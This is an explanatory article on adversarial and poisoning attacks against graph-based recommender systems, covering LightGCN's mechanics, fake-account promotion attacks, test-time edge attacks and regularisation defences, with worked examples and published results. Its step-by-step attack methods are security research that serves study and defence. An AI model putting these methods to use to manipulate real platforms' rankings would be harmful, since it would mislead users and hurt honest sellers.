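# Adversarial attacks on graph-based recommender systems and regularisation as a defence

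## How a graph-based recommender turns interactions into a ranking

A recommender system chooses a few products, films or posts to show each visitor to a website whose catalogue is too large to browse. Most such systems use collaborative filtering, which infers what one person will like from the recorded behaviour of all users, on the assumption that people who behaved alike in the past have similar tastes. Graph-based recommenders are a type of collaborative filtering that treats users and items as nodes in a network, and each click, purchase or rating as a link between a user and an item.

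Anyone who can open an account can add links to the graph of interactions. In an adversarial attack, the attacker adds or removes a few interactions so that the system shows other people something it otherwise wouldn't, such as a poor product that the attacker sells. One family of defences uses regularisation, which is any term or constraint in training that limits how the model fits its data. Whether such a defence can work depends on where the interactions enter the calculation of the ranking.

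### The interaction matrix and its graph

For M users and N items, the interaction matrix R has one row per user and one column per item, with a 1 where the user has interacted with the item and a 0 elsewhere. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) point out in *BPR* that the zeros include both items the user does not want and items the user might want later. The recommender has to find the items in the second group.

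Nearly all cells of R are empty. *LightGCN* (He, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of Gowalla, a dataset of check-ins at physical places, with 29,858 users, 40,981 places and 1,027,370 interactions. These interactions fill less than 0.1 per cent of R and average about 34 per user.

The user-item graph holds the same information as R, with one edge for every 1. Its adjacency matrix A lists all users and then all items along both sides:

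$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & R \\ R^{T} & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two zero blocks reflect the fact that users never link directly to other users, nor items to other items. The degree d of a node is its number of edges, which measures a user's activity or an item's popularity.

Suppose Ana has clicked on a novel and an atlas, and Ben on the atlas and a cookbook. Each click is an edge in the graph, so Ana, Ben and the atlas have degree 2, and the novel and the cookbook have degree 1. Ana is connected to the cookbook only by a path of three edges, through the atlas and Ben. *Neural Graph Collaborative Filtering* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) bases its model on paths of this kind. The first two edges link people who share an item, and the third leads to an item the first person has not clicked on. Several such paths to the same item are stronger evidence for recommending it than one.

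### LightGCN, step by step

LightGCN, the model of He and colleagues, is the simplest widely used way of turning those paths into scores. It gives every user and every item an embedding, a vector of numbers (64 in the original experiments). These starting embeddings, written e⁽⁰⁾, begin as random values that training adjusts. They are the only values the model learns, about 4.5 million numbers for Gowalla.

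Next comes message passing: the model computes a new vector for each node from the vectors of its neighbours. For a user u with neighbouring items N(u), layer k+1 is

$$e_u^{(k+1)} = \sum_{i \in N(u)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u}\sqrt{d_i}}\; e_i^{(k)}$$

and the rule for items is the same with the roles exchanged. People often describe this as averaging over neighbours, though strictly it is a weighted sum, since the weights need not add up to one. The degrees in the denominator stop the vectors from growing at every layer. When He and colleagues took the normalisation out altogether, training became numerically unstable, and when they kept only one of the two square roots, accuracy fell markedly.

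In the example, Ana's vector after one layer is 0.71 times the novel's starting vector plus 0.5 times the atlas's. After two layers it is 0.75 times her own starting vector plus 0.25 times Ben's, and the cookbook arrives at the third layer with a weight of 0.18. For two different users u and v in general, the weight of v in u's second-layer vector is

$$c_{v \to u} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u}\sqrt{d_v}} \sum_{i \in N(u) \cap N(v)} \frac{1}{d_i}$$

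Another user has more weight when they share more items with the target user, when those items are less popular, and when the other user is less active.

If a third account clicks on the atlas and the cookbook, Ana's second-layer vector changes once the model has retrained, even though she has done nothing. It now consists of 0.67 parts Ana, 0.17 parts Ben and 0.17 parts newcomer. The new clicks add a path from Ana to the cookbook, but they also raise the degrees of both books, so the cookbook's weight at the third layer falls from 0.18 to 0.17. Choosing which false clicks to add is therefore a problem in its own right, because each one changes many weights at once and not all of them in the attacker's favour.

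After K layers (three usually suffice) the model adds up the vectors from all of them, the starting one included:

$$e_u = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \alpha_k\, e_u^{(k)}, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{K+1}$$

Using only the last layer works less reliably. Repeated mixing makes the vectors of different nodes too similar, an effect called over-smoothing. In He and colleagues' tests, a variant that used only the last layer mostly performed best with two layers, and it performed worst with four. The score of item i for user u is the inner product of their final vectors, ŷ_ui = e_u · e_i. The system sorts the items by score, leaves out those the user already has, and shows the top K, where K is the length of the list, not the number of layers.

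The model computes scores from the starting embeddings using fixed arithmetic on the graph. If someone changes an edge after training and the model is run on the new graph, the scores change even though the learned parameters stay the same.

### The training loss and weight decay

Training needs a loss, a number that falls as the rankings improve. LightGCN uses the Bayesian Personalised Ranking (BPR) loss, devised by Rendle and colleagues. BPR uses triples of a user u, an item i that u has interacted with, and an item j that u has not. The model should score i above j.

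$$L = -\sum_{(u,i,j)} \ln \sigma(\hat y_{ui} - \hat y_{uj}) \;+\; \lambda \lVert E^{(0)} \rVert^2, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

E⁽⁰⁾ is the table of all starting embeddings. The loss for a triple is 0.69 when its two items have equal scores. It falls to 0.13 if item i scores 2 higher than the other item, and rises to 2.13 if i scores 2 lower. The Gowalla dataset yields about 42 billion triples, so training samples them at random instead of going through them all.

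LightGCN uses each interaction both as an edge along which it passes vectors and as a training example. A fake user who clicks on a target item therefore adds new paths to the graph and training triples in which the target should score higher than an item the user did not click.

The last term of the loss is weight decay, the most basic form of regularisation in these models. It adds the squared length of the embeddings, multiplied by λ, to the loss. Without it, once i scores higher than j, the model can always lower the loss on that triple by lengthening the vectors. Doubling every starting embedding, for example, quadruples every score difference but leaves every ranking unchanged. The penalty makes each training step also shrink all embeddings by a small fixed proportion, so a vector stays long only if the training data keep lengthening it. Rendle and colleagues derive the term from a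 normal prior centred on zero for every parameter.

They also explain more generally why recommenders need measures against overfitting, such as regularisation. Many earlier methods trained a model to output 1 for every filled cell of R and 0 for every empty one. A model flexible enough to do that perfectly would give 0 to every item it might recommend, so it could not rank them. Those methods avoided this only because they used measures against overfitting.

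Too much weight decay lowers accuracy. He and colleagues found that the best λ was 0.0001 on Gowalla and on Amazon-Book, a dataset of book interactions, and 0.001 on Yelp2018, a dataset of local businesses. Accuracy dropped quickly above 0.001. LightGCN still beat its predecessor with λ at zero, so weight decay helps this model only modestly in normal use. The weight decay term depends only on the length of the vectors, so it does not distinguish between honest and false data.

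### Three other designs

Wang and colleagues introduced NGCF, LightGCN's predecessor, in 2019. It passes messages over the same graph but multiplies them by trainable weight matrices, adds a term for the element-by-element product of the user's and the item's vectors, applies a nonlinear function at each layer, and joins the layers' vectors end to end instead of summing them. Xiangnan He and colleagues developed LightGCN by removing parts like these. When they removed the matrices and the nonlinear function, NGCF's recall on Gowalla rose from 0.1547 to 0.1742.

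UltraGCN goes further and drops message passing. Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *UltraGCN*, worked out the condition that embeddings would satisfy after infinitely many layers and wrote it into the loss as a constraint term:

$$L_C = -\sum_{(u,i)} \beta_{ui} \ln \sigma(e_u \cdot e_i) - \sum_{(u,j)} \beta_{uj} \ln \sigma(-e_u \cdot e_j), \qquad \beta_{ui} = \frac{1}{d_u}\sqrt{\frac{d_u+1}{d_i+1}}$$

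The first sum runs over real interactions and the second over randomly drawn pairs without one, which keep the vectors from all collapsing into the same point. The factor β gives less weight to a pair if the user is very active or the item very popular. The main loss, L_BCE, has the same form without β. It is a binary cross-entropy, which scores each pair separately, whereas BPR compares two. With weight decay on the user embeddings U and the item embeddings V, the loss is L_BCE + γL_C + λ(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²), and the full model adds a term for items that often occur together. Mao and colleagues report that UltraGCN trained more than ten times faster than LightGCN on Amazon-Book, where a three-layer LightGCN needed over 700 passes through the data. Because UltraGCN does not use the graph when it computes scores, an attacker's change to an edge has no effect until somebody retrains the model.

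Older graph recommenders do not learn embeddings. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) examines a type that uses a random walk. The walker starts at user u and at each step either jumps back to u, with a fixed restart probability, or moves along an edge chosen in proportion to its rating. In the long run, the walker spends a stable share of its time at each node, called the stationary probability, and the system recommends the items with the largest shares among those u has not rated. Fang and colleagues say that eBay and Huawei's app store have deployed graph-based recommenders.

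### Measuring accuracy and measuring an attack

To test a recommender, researchers hide some of each user's interactions, train on the rest and check whether the hidden items appear in the recommended list. Recall@K is the share of a user's hidden items that appear in the top K, averaged over users. LightGCN's best Recall@20 on Gowalla is 0.183, compared with 0.157 for NGCF. This means that LightGCN's list of twenty places contains, on average, about 18 per cent of a user's hidden places. Figures this low are normal when the candidates include every item the user has not interacted with in the training data.

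Recall does not depend on the order of items within the list, but NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) does. It gives a hidden item at position r a credit of 1/log₂(r+1) and divides the total by the highest total possible. For example, if a user has three hidden items and a list of five contains two of them, at positions 1 and 4, the total credit is 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. A perfect list would have all three at the top, for a total of 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13, so NDCG@5 is 0.67. If the two items were at positions 4 and 5 instead, NDCG@5 would fall to 0.38, while Recall@5 would stay at two thirds.

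Neither number measures whether an attack has succeeded. A promotion attack tries to get one chosen target item into many people's lists, and the usual measure of its success is the target's hit ratio. Fang and colleagues define this as the fraction of normal users, excluding fake ones, whose top-N list includes the target. (Accuracy studies sometimes use the same name for hits on hidden items, a different quantity.) If lists of ten were filled at random from Gowalla's places, any given place would reach about 0.02 per cent of users, so a small hit ratio can still be a large gain. *IndirectAD*, a promotion attack from 2025, reaches a hit ratio of 0.93 per cent in lists of twenty for targets that were already popular.

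An attack can raise a target item's hit ratio while barely changing recall, because adding one item to a list of fifty displaces very little. *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports Recall@50 for overall quality and the hit ratio at 50 for the attacker's success. A defence paper that reports only recall or NDCG under attack has not tested protection against item promotion.

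### Which models researchers still attack

LightGCN remains the common test bed. Wang, Gao and colleagues use it as the baseline for four contrastive models, which add a training term that pulls together two altered views of the same node. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), Xie, Yang and colleagues attack LightGCN, one of its contrastive variants, SGL, and two models that factorise R without passing messages. *On the Vulnerability of Graph Learning-based Collaborative Filtering* (2023) uses a two-layer LightGCN as its surrogate, a stand-in for planning attacks on a system the attacker cannot inspect. However, the experiment on item popularity in *IndirectAD* (2025) uses no graph-based models, and its three victims are WRMF, ItemAE and Mult-VAE.

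NGCF still appears in general work outside security, such as *On the Impact of Graph Neural Networks in Recommender Systems* (2025), which sets out its formula. The random-walk recommender matters mainly because Fang and colleagues attacked it in what they describe as the first systematic study of poisoning against graph-based systems.

Researchers currently use UltraGCN to test regularisation. In *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) replace its weight decay with a penalty on the largest row norm of the score matrix and measure NDCG@10 as the attack grows stronger. The attack changes the learned embeddings directly and leaves R unchanged.

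## What an attacker can change, and what is at stake

An attacker needs write access to the trained model to change an embedding directly, as Tsyganov and colleagues do in their test, but only needs an account to add a false click. Researchers study both attacks, and also an intermediate case in which the attacker alters the graph that a trained model uses. A defence that works against one of these attacks may do little against the others, because they affect the calculation at different points.

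### Edges, training data and embeddings

Let P be the adjacency matrix with LightGCN's degree weights in place of its ones, so that each layer of message passing is one multiplication by P, and let E be the table of final embeddings. With a hat on everything that the attack alters, the three kinds of perturbation are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{test-time edge attack:} \quad & \hat E = \sum_k \alpha_k \hat P^{\,k} E^{(0)} \\
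\text{poisoning attack:} \quad & \hat E = \sum_k \alpha_k \hat P^{\,k} \hat E^{(0)} \\
\text{embedding perturbation:} \quad & \hat E = E + \Delta, \quad \lVert \Delta_v \rVert \le \varepsilon \text{ for every node } v
\end{aligned}
$$

In a test-time edge attack, the attacker changes edges after training, and the operator runs the trained model on the altered graph. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) calls attacks at this stage evasion attacks. In the earlier example, deleting Ben's click on the atlas cuts the only path from Ana to the cookbook, so the cookbook's weight in Ana's third-layer vector drops from 0.18 to zero.

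A poisoning attack changes the data before training, so the starting embeddings change as well. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the attacker's task as two nested optimisations. The inner one trains the model on genuine and false data together. The outer one adjusts the false data so that the trained model serves the attacker's goal. This takes a lot of computation because, in principle, every adjustment requires another round of training.

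An embedding perturbation changes the embeddings directly, without changing the graph. The vector Δ can point in any direction as long as it is no longer than ε, and there may be no set of clicks that would produce it. But a few false clicks may move an embedding further than ε. Training a model to withstand the worst Δ therefore protects it against false data only if the shifts those data cause stay within ε, and this has to be measured.

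According to Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness in Fairness against Edge-level Perturbations in GNN-based Recommendation*, someone with access to the stored adjacency matrix could carry out a test-time edge attack. LightGCN and NGCF normally recommend from stored final embeddings, so the attacker must also get the system to compute them again. GCMC, an autoencoder model in the same study, is easier to attack because it runs the whole calculation each time. An outsider could mount such an attack only if the platform fed new clicks into a trained model between two rounds of training. Newly registered accounts would not help, because collaborative filtering models generally cannot handle a new user until somebody updates the models (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023, *Robust Recommender System*). Outsiders can also rarely alter a genuine user's history.

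Outsiders can poison the training data by registering accounts, clicking, and waiting for the next training run, but they normally cannot alter embeddings directly. The nearest exception is a federated recommender, where users' own devices compute training updates and send them to a server. A participant there can upload false gradients, which Wang, Yu and colleagues call model poisoning.

Attacks are not always labelled according to these distinctions in the literature. Boratto and colleagues call their attacks "poisoning-like", although the attacks replace the graph at inference and leave the model's parameters unchanged. Retraining would have been impractical because they wanted to test 108 combinations of dataset, model, type of edge change and fairness measure, and to follow each through its intermediate stages.

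### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker can read everything about the model, including its parameters and gradients. Grey-box attacks assume partial access. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model and usually plans the attack on a surrogate before applying the same changes to the real system. Some black-box attackers instead query the real system and adjust the attack based on its outputs. Even a surrogate with the right architecture only approximates the real model, because training from different initial values can produce quite a different model, as *On the Vulnerability of Graph Learning-based Collaborative Filtering* notes.

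The term "black-box" describes an attacker's access to the model but doesn't specify how much data the attacker has. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, assume that a black-box attacker can obtain all or part of the training data, since many sites show their users' ratings publicly. *IndirectAD* assumes the attacker can obtain part of the data, and mentions that Amazon and Steam have released some of theirs. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, assumed the attacker had only broad statistics and other public information.

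Boratto and colleagues take an extreme case, giving the attacker both the model and the held-out test interactions. These interactions stand for choices that people have yet to make, and no real attacker has them. The researchers wanted a powerful attack to study how far fairness could deteriorate, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

### What the attacker wants

Lam and Riedl distinguish "push" attacks, which get an item recommended more often, from "nuke" attacks, which make fewer people see it. An attacker may also try to spoil everyone's recommendations until users stop trusting the system. Sellers could benefit from the first two kinds of attack, and a competing platform from the third.

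Promoting an item (pushing) and demoting one (nuking) are closely related, because a list of fixed length has room for a new item only if another drops out. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) therefore concentrates on promotion, since an attacker can demote an item by promoting others until it falls off the list. A seller may want both at once. *Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation*, a January 2005 workshop paper by Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, describes a segmented attack, which raises an item above its rivals among a particular group of users, such as one romance novel among romance readers. Fake users who rate the novel highly and its rivals poorly will not achieve this, because real romance readers like some of those rivals and the fake users no longer resemble them.

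Some more recent attacks aim to worsen a recommender's treatment of a group. Wang and Ge measure unfairness as the difference in average recommendation quality between men and women. Their attack uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) to choose each fake user's items one at a time, and then the user's stated gender. The attacker periodically retrains a surrogate on the fake data generated so far, and the reward is the gender gap in the surrogate's recommendation quality.

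On MovieLens-1M, a dataset of a million film ratings, this widened LightGCN's gap in NDCG@50 between men and women from 0.19 to 0.27 points out of 100. Both groups lost accuracy, men from 6.06 to 5.90 and women from 5.87 to 5.63. The damage was greater on a small Last.fm dataset of music listening, where the gap grew from 2.15 to 4.02. Women's NDCG fell by about a fifth there and men's by a tenth, and an operator who tracks accuracy would almost certainly notice losses that large.

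Wang and Ge also attacked a LightGCN trained with a penalty on the difference between the two groups' training losses, which is a form of regularisation. On MovieLens-1M its NDCG gap rose from 0.09 to 0.14, still smaller than the ordinary model's gap without any attack. Its gap in F1, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.30 to 0.36, above the ordinary model's 0.32 without an attack.

Boratto and colleagues pursued the same goal by changing edges at test time. On MovieLens-1M, both adding and deleting edges raised the disparity in LightGCN's precision between user groups by more than 1,000 per cent. NGCF was the least sensitive of their three models overall. They also measured fairness towards providers by comparing the exposure of popular items with that of the rest. The edge changes had much less effect on this, partly because the original recommendations were often already close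 to maximally unfair.

Deleting interactions harmed fairness more reliably than adding them, and on the user side, most of the deleted interactions belonged to the group that was already worse off. An outsider can add clicks but cannot normally delete other people's, so deletion is also harder to carry out.

### How small a small attack is

Papers state the perturbation budget in different units, so the same attack can look tiny or enormous. *On the Vulnerability of Graph Learning-based Collaborative Filtering* lets its attacker change, by default, up to 60 per cent of the target user's edges and 60 per cent of the target item's. An average user in the Gowalla data described earlier has 34 edges, which allows 20 changes. Those changes largely rewrite that user's history but amount to only 0.002 per cent of the graph's million edges.

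Poisoning budgets usually give the number of fake users as a share of all users and limit how many interactions each can have. *IndirectAD* calculates that a budget of one per cent means 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. Its own lower budget of 0.05 per cent would require 500. On MovieLens-1M, which has about 6,000 users, 0.05 per cent is three accounts, and it is an open question whether an effect measured with three accounts would carry over to 500 on a large platform.

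Wang and Ge's budget is far larger. They add 180 fake users to the 6,040 in MovieLens-1M (3 per cent) and 60 to the 587 in Last.fm (10 per cent). Each fake MovieLens user has 160 interactions, roughly as many as the average genuine user. At the MovieLens ratio, an attack on a platform with a million users would need about 30,000 accounts and nearly five million interactions.

Besides the number of accounts an attack needs, Lam and Riedl count the effort of learning about the system and getting past obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Platforms also limit registrations per device or internet address. *IndirectAD* says that a low share of fake users does not get an attacker past bot or fraud detection, and that its experiments do not test an attack against all these safeguards together. Sellers can avoid fake accounts by paying real customers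 for ratings. *Revisiting Item Promotion in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2022) counts the budget in added ratings, which a seller might buy with vouchers, for example.

For embedding perturbations, the budget is the perturbation's length ε, which does not translate directly into clicks or accounts. A perturbation of fixed length disturbs long embeddings less than short ones, so a model can look more robust at the same ε merely because its embeddings are longer. This makes robustness results at a given ε hard to compare without knowing how long the embeddings are.

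Some studies do not limit the number of edges that can be changed. Boratto and colleagues penalise this number without capping it, so their largest effects do not correspond to any fixed budget.

### From shilling to graph attacks

Burke and colleagues observe that in most information systems, an unknown user being able to change how the system behaves would already amount to an attack. A recommender has to allow it, since its purpose is to adapt to what the public chooses. In their example, Alice wants book recommendations and Eve has a book to sell. Seven genuine users have rated various books, and the one most similar to Alice gave Eve's book the lowest possible rating, so the system predicts 0.0 for Alice. Eve then registers five fake users who copy the genuine users' ratings but give her book the maximum. One of them now matches Alice exactly, and the prediction rises to 1.0 although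 Alice has done nothing.

Message passing can carry such effects to users several steps away. Lam and Riedl also cite an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which users shifted their own ratings towards manipulated predictions. If this happens on a live site, honest users' ratings reinforce the attack.

The early literature called these attacks shilling, after the shill who poses as a satisfied customer. Burke and colleagues credit O'Mahony and colleagues with the pioneering study of how well collaborative filtering withstands them. Lam and Riedl then experimented on film ratings by adding 25 to 100 fake users who rated every film in the system. In the simplest version, all ratings except the target's were drawn at random from a bell curve with a mean of 3.6. According to Burke and colleagues' summary, a variant that centres each rating on that film's average was significantly more effective,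 and recommenders that compare items were generally more resistant than those that compare users.

Later attackers also had their fake users rate very popular items, so that they resembled more real users. Such fixed strategies leave patterns that a defender can learn to recognise, and Wang, Yu and colleagues give this as one reason researchers moved on to fake profiles optimised against a model. Fang and colleagues brought poisoning to graph-based recommenders in 2018. By 2024, the survey by Wang, Yu and colleagues covered 48 papers on poisoning attacks and 46 on defences.

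Manipulation outside the laboratory is just as old. Lam and Riedl report that Sony Pictures admitted in June 2001 to promoting films with quotes from invented critics. They add that Amazon had found its recommenders open to abuse at least twice, and that eBay was continually dealing with members who bought good feedback from others. Zhang and colleagues cite later press reports. In 2018, the *New York Times* covered the trade in fake YouTube views, and the BBC reported on false reviews that could affect £23 billion of spending by British customers. In 2021, the *Guardian* reported that Facebook employees had found more than 30 cases of political manipulation, involving 25 countries.

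These cases show that people will pay for false reviews, views and ratings, which can be used in a poisoning attack. None shows that false edges changed the output of a deployed graph-based recommender. The effects on graph-based models were measured on public datasets, with researchers acting as both attacker and operator. However, the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety, because a promotion attack can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. Lam and Riedl, whose group ran a film recommender, suspected for this reason that their system might already be under attack without their knowing.

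## Changing a few edges around one user

A test-time edge attack changes the links from which a trained model computes its vectors, without changing the model itself. In the smallest case, the attacker wants to move one target item up one user's list. For simplicity, suppose the user's vector is the unweighted mean of her linked items' vectors, and the item vectors stay fixed.

The user has links to two items, with vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and her vector is their average, (0.8, 0.4). The target item has the vector (0, 1) and scores 0.40 for her. A rival item with the vector (0.96, 0.28) scores 0.88. The attacker adds one link, to an item with the vector (−0.8, 0.6), which moves her vector to (0.267, 0.467). The target now scores 0.467 and the rival 0.387, so the target ranks above the rival.

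The target's score rose by only 0.07, while the rival's fell by 0.49. The false link works mainly by pulling the user's vector away from the items she likes. It connects her to an item that scored −0.40 for her before the attack, the lowest of any item in the example.

### From ranks to scores

Xu, Li and colleagues turned this effect into an attack in *On the Vulnerability of Graph Learning-based Collaborative Filtering* (2023). To their knowledge, it was the first attack aimed at the rankings of graph-based recommenders that use message passing. For a user u and a target item i with no link between them, the attacker looks for an altered adjacency matrix Â that solves

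$$\max_{\hat A}\; \text{rank}_{ui}(A) - \text{rank}_{ui}(\hat A) \quad \text{with at most } \varepsilon d_k \text{ changed links at every node } k.$$

Here ε is a share of a node's degree, not the length of a vector. The attacker is not allowed to link u to i directly. Such a link would be pointless on many sites anyway, because the system doesn't recommend items the user already has.

A rank is a whole number, which makes it hard to optimise. A slight change in the user's vector usually leaves the rank where it was, until the target passes a rival and the rank jumps by one. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives no hint of which link to change. Xu and colleagues replace the rank with scores, which change smoothly. Their first substitute is the target's score after the attack, ẑ_ui, where z is the inner product passed through σ. The second also subtracts the average score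 of the set B, the items that rank above the target:

$$T = \hat z_{ui} - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{k \in B} \hat z_{uk}$$

The worked example shows why the subtraction matters. An attacker who can add only one link and considers only the target's score would choose an item with the same vector as the target. The user's vector then becomes (0.533, 0.6) and the target's score rises to 0.60, but the rival still leads with 0.68. The link to the item with vector (−0.8, 0.6) raises the target's score less but puts the target ahead of the rival.

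### Searching one link at a time

An attacker with twenty changes to make cannot try every combination of twenty links, so Xu and colleagues use a greedy search. Each round tests one change for every item in the catalogue, adding a link if the user has none and deleting it if she has one. The search keeps the change that gives the highest T and starts the next round from the altered graph. It may miss links that help only in combination. For an average Gowalla user with 34 links and a budget of 0.6, it needs 20 rounds and about 820,000 trial changes. The budget would also allow changes around the target item, but Xu and colleagues leave these out to save time.

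Running the full model for every trial would mean passing vectors along a million edges twice. Xu and colleagues avoid this by holding the item vectors fixed and recomputing only the target user's vector. They also update the two-layer weights instead of recalculating them. In the LightGCN formula given earlier, the weight of another user v in u's second-layer vector depends on a sum over the items they share. When the attacker links u to item j, this sum gains one term, 1/(d_j + 1), for every user v who also has a link to j. The degree of u rises by one, and nothing else in the formula changes for these users. For instance, linking Ana to the cookbook raises her sum with Ben from 0.5 to 1 and Ben's weight in her vector from 0.25 to 0.41. Updating each weight takes the same small amount of computation however large the graph is. Xu and colleagues ran all their experiments on a desktop computer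 with six processor cores.

Holding the item vectors fixed is an approximation, since an item's vector also shifts when it gains a link.

### Why gradients mislead on yes-or-no edges

A quicker method treats the entries of A as continuous numbers, computes the derivative of the target's score with respect to all of them at once, and changes the link with the most promising derivative. Xu and colleagues compare their search with an attack of this type, adapted from the Fast Gradient Sign Method, a standard attack on image classifiers. A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, which an attacker can make to a pixel but not to a link, because a link either exists or does not.

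In the worked example, an attacker who follows the derivative makes the wrong change. The derivative predicts that adding a link to an item with the target's own vector will raise the target's score by 0.30, and that deleting the link to (1, 0) will raise it by 0.20. The true rises are 0.20 and 0.40, so the attacker adds a link when the deletion would have raised the score twice as much. The predictions are wrong because the links are averaged together. As a new link's weight grows from 0 to 1, it adds to the total weight, so each further increase counts for less, while the remaining links count for more as an old link's weight shrinks.

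Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, studied this error in attacks on models that classify the nodes of a graph. They use ordinary derivatives only to shortlist links. For each shortlisted link, they average the derivative at several values between 0 and 1, which closely approximates the true effect of adding or removing the link.

They also found that derivatives depend on the surrogate's random starting values. Over 500 repetitions, the derivative averaged about 0.007 for one edge and about 0.004 for another. Attacking the first edge did more damage, but the two ranges overlapped, so an attacker with a single surrogate could easily pick the second. They address this by carrying over part of the derivative from each step of the attack to the next, which takes less computation than training several surrogates.

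Boratto and colleagues handle yes-or-no links differently in their later work on fairness. They learn a continuous number for every candidate link, squeeze it between 0 and 1, and round it. The model therefore always runs on a graph where each link is either present or absent, while the attack can still adjust the continuous numbers.

### How far the target moved

Xu and colleagues tested their attack on LastFM (music listening), Gowalla and Yelp2018, with 60 random user-item pairs. Twenty of the target items started in the top 20 of the user's ranking, twenty between 20th and 100th place, and twenty between 100th and 500th. All models had two layers and 64-dimensional embeddings. The attack budget was 0.6 of a node's degree.

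They measure success by the deviation rate, which compares the old rank r with the new rank r̂:

$$DR = \frac{\hat r - r}{\max(\hat r,\, r)}$$

The deviation rate lies between −1 and 1, and negative values mean that the item has moved up. A rise from 10th to 2nd place gives −0.8, and so does a rise from 500th to 100th. In a list of twenty, the first item becomes much more prominent while the second still doesn't appear, so the deviation rate alone does not show whether a user would see the target.

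| Attack | Model attacked | LastFM | Gowalla | Yelp2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search, white-box | LightGCN | −0.886 | −0.846 | −0.834 |
| Gradient, white-box | LightGCN | −0.802 | −0.694 | −0.733 |
| Greedy search, black-box | LightGCN | −0.817 | −0.697 | −0.654 |
| Gradient, black-box | LightGCN | −0.756 | −0.629 | −0.606 |
| Greedy search, black-box | NGCF | −0.470 | −0.375 | −0.326 |
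| Gradient, black-box | NGCF | −0.388 | −0.255 | −0.223 |

A rate of −0.886 means the new rank is about 11 per cent of the old one. Subtracting the rivals' scores from the target's contributed a good deal to the attack's effect. Without the subtraction, the white-box rate on Gowalla was −0.723 instead of −0.846.

In the black-box tests on LightGCN, the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim, but differences between their training runs still weakened the attack on every dataset, most of all on Yelp2018. The averages also include many modest results. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the absolute value of the deviation rate is at least 0.8. By that standard, the black-box attack succeeded for 65 per cent of the pairs on LastFM, but only 23 per cent on Gowalla and 22 per cent on Yelp2018.

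The attack was much weaker on NGCF. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their surrogate, a LightGCN, which resembles NGCF less closely. They did not optimise an attack against NGCF itself, so their results cannot show whether it is also inherently harder to attack. Later experiments by Boratto and colleagues suggest that it is, because NGCF was the least sensitive model overall even though their attack had full access to each model. They think NGCF's weight matrices and nonlinear function may dampen the effect of altered links. However, they measured fairness rather than the rank of a target item, and NGCF was strongly affected in one of their tests, on a dataset of only 346 users and 20 insurance products.

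### A budget of sixty per cent

The worked example shows why a budget matters more as a share of the user's own links than as a share of the whole graph, where a budget of 0.6 is tiny. Her genuine links favour the rival by 0.48 on average, and the false link favours the target by 1.2, so in a plain mean the attacker needs more than 0.4 false links for every genuine one. If the user had 34 links with the same average, 14 false links as strong as the first would put the target ahead, and a budget of 0.6 allows 20.

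When Xu and colleagues varied the budget on LastFM from 0.2 to 1.4, the attack grew stronger up to a budget of about 0.8 or 1.0 and then levelled off. With the largest budgets, the white-box deviation rate went beyond −0.95 and nearly 90 per cent of the attacks succeeded. The researchers consider budgets above 1.0 usually impractical.

Researchers have not agreed on how small a change to a graph must be to count as unnoticeable. For images, they can cap the change so that a viewer sees no difference. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, point out that the equivalent for graphs still needs to be worked out. One candidate they list is the Jaccard similarity, the number of links two versions of a graph share divided by the number that occur in either. If an attacker adds 20 links to a customer's history of 34, the similarity is 0.63, and if the attacker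 deletes 20, it is 0.41, but a customer who looked through her own purchases would probably notice either change.

Xu and colleagues found that the false links chosen by the attack tended to join users and items whose vectors were further apart than those joined by genuine links. They based a defence on this difference.

The attack is best seen as a test of how sensitive a trained model is to the links in its graph. Even an attacker with the necessary access would affect the ranking of only one item for one person with each attack.

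### Putting one item into many lists

A seller would rather reach many people with a few links. *Revisiting Item Promotion in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering*, which Wang, Liu and Shen presented at the AAAI conference in 2023, attacks the same kind of trained model to promote a target item. The attacker persuades a few existing users to interact with the item, for instance by sending them vouchers, and leaves everyone else's history unchanged.

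A link between user v and the target brings v's vector into the target's. People with tastes like v's then give the target a higher score, because it has moved closer to them. The attacker has to find the users whose links would have this effect on the largest number of lists. Wang, Liu and Shen maximise

$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{u}\Big[\lambda \ln \sigma(\hat y_{ut}) - (1-\lambda)\!\!\sum_{j \in \text{top-}K(u),\, j \neq t}\!\! \ln \sigma(\hat y_{uj})\Big]$$

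for a target item t, with λ set to 0.5. The first term rewards a higher score for the target, and the second rewards lower scores for the items now in each user's list. Finding the exact optimum is computationally infeasible, so they compute the derivative of L for every possible link to the target and add the links with the largest values. They do not consider links to other items. This reduces the number of derivatives on Gowalla from 1.2 billion, one for each cell of R, to 29,858, one for each user. They prove that links to the target have the largest derivatives only for a one-layer model under a restrictive condition, but report that the same held for the trained multi-layer models they examined.

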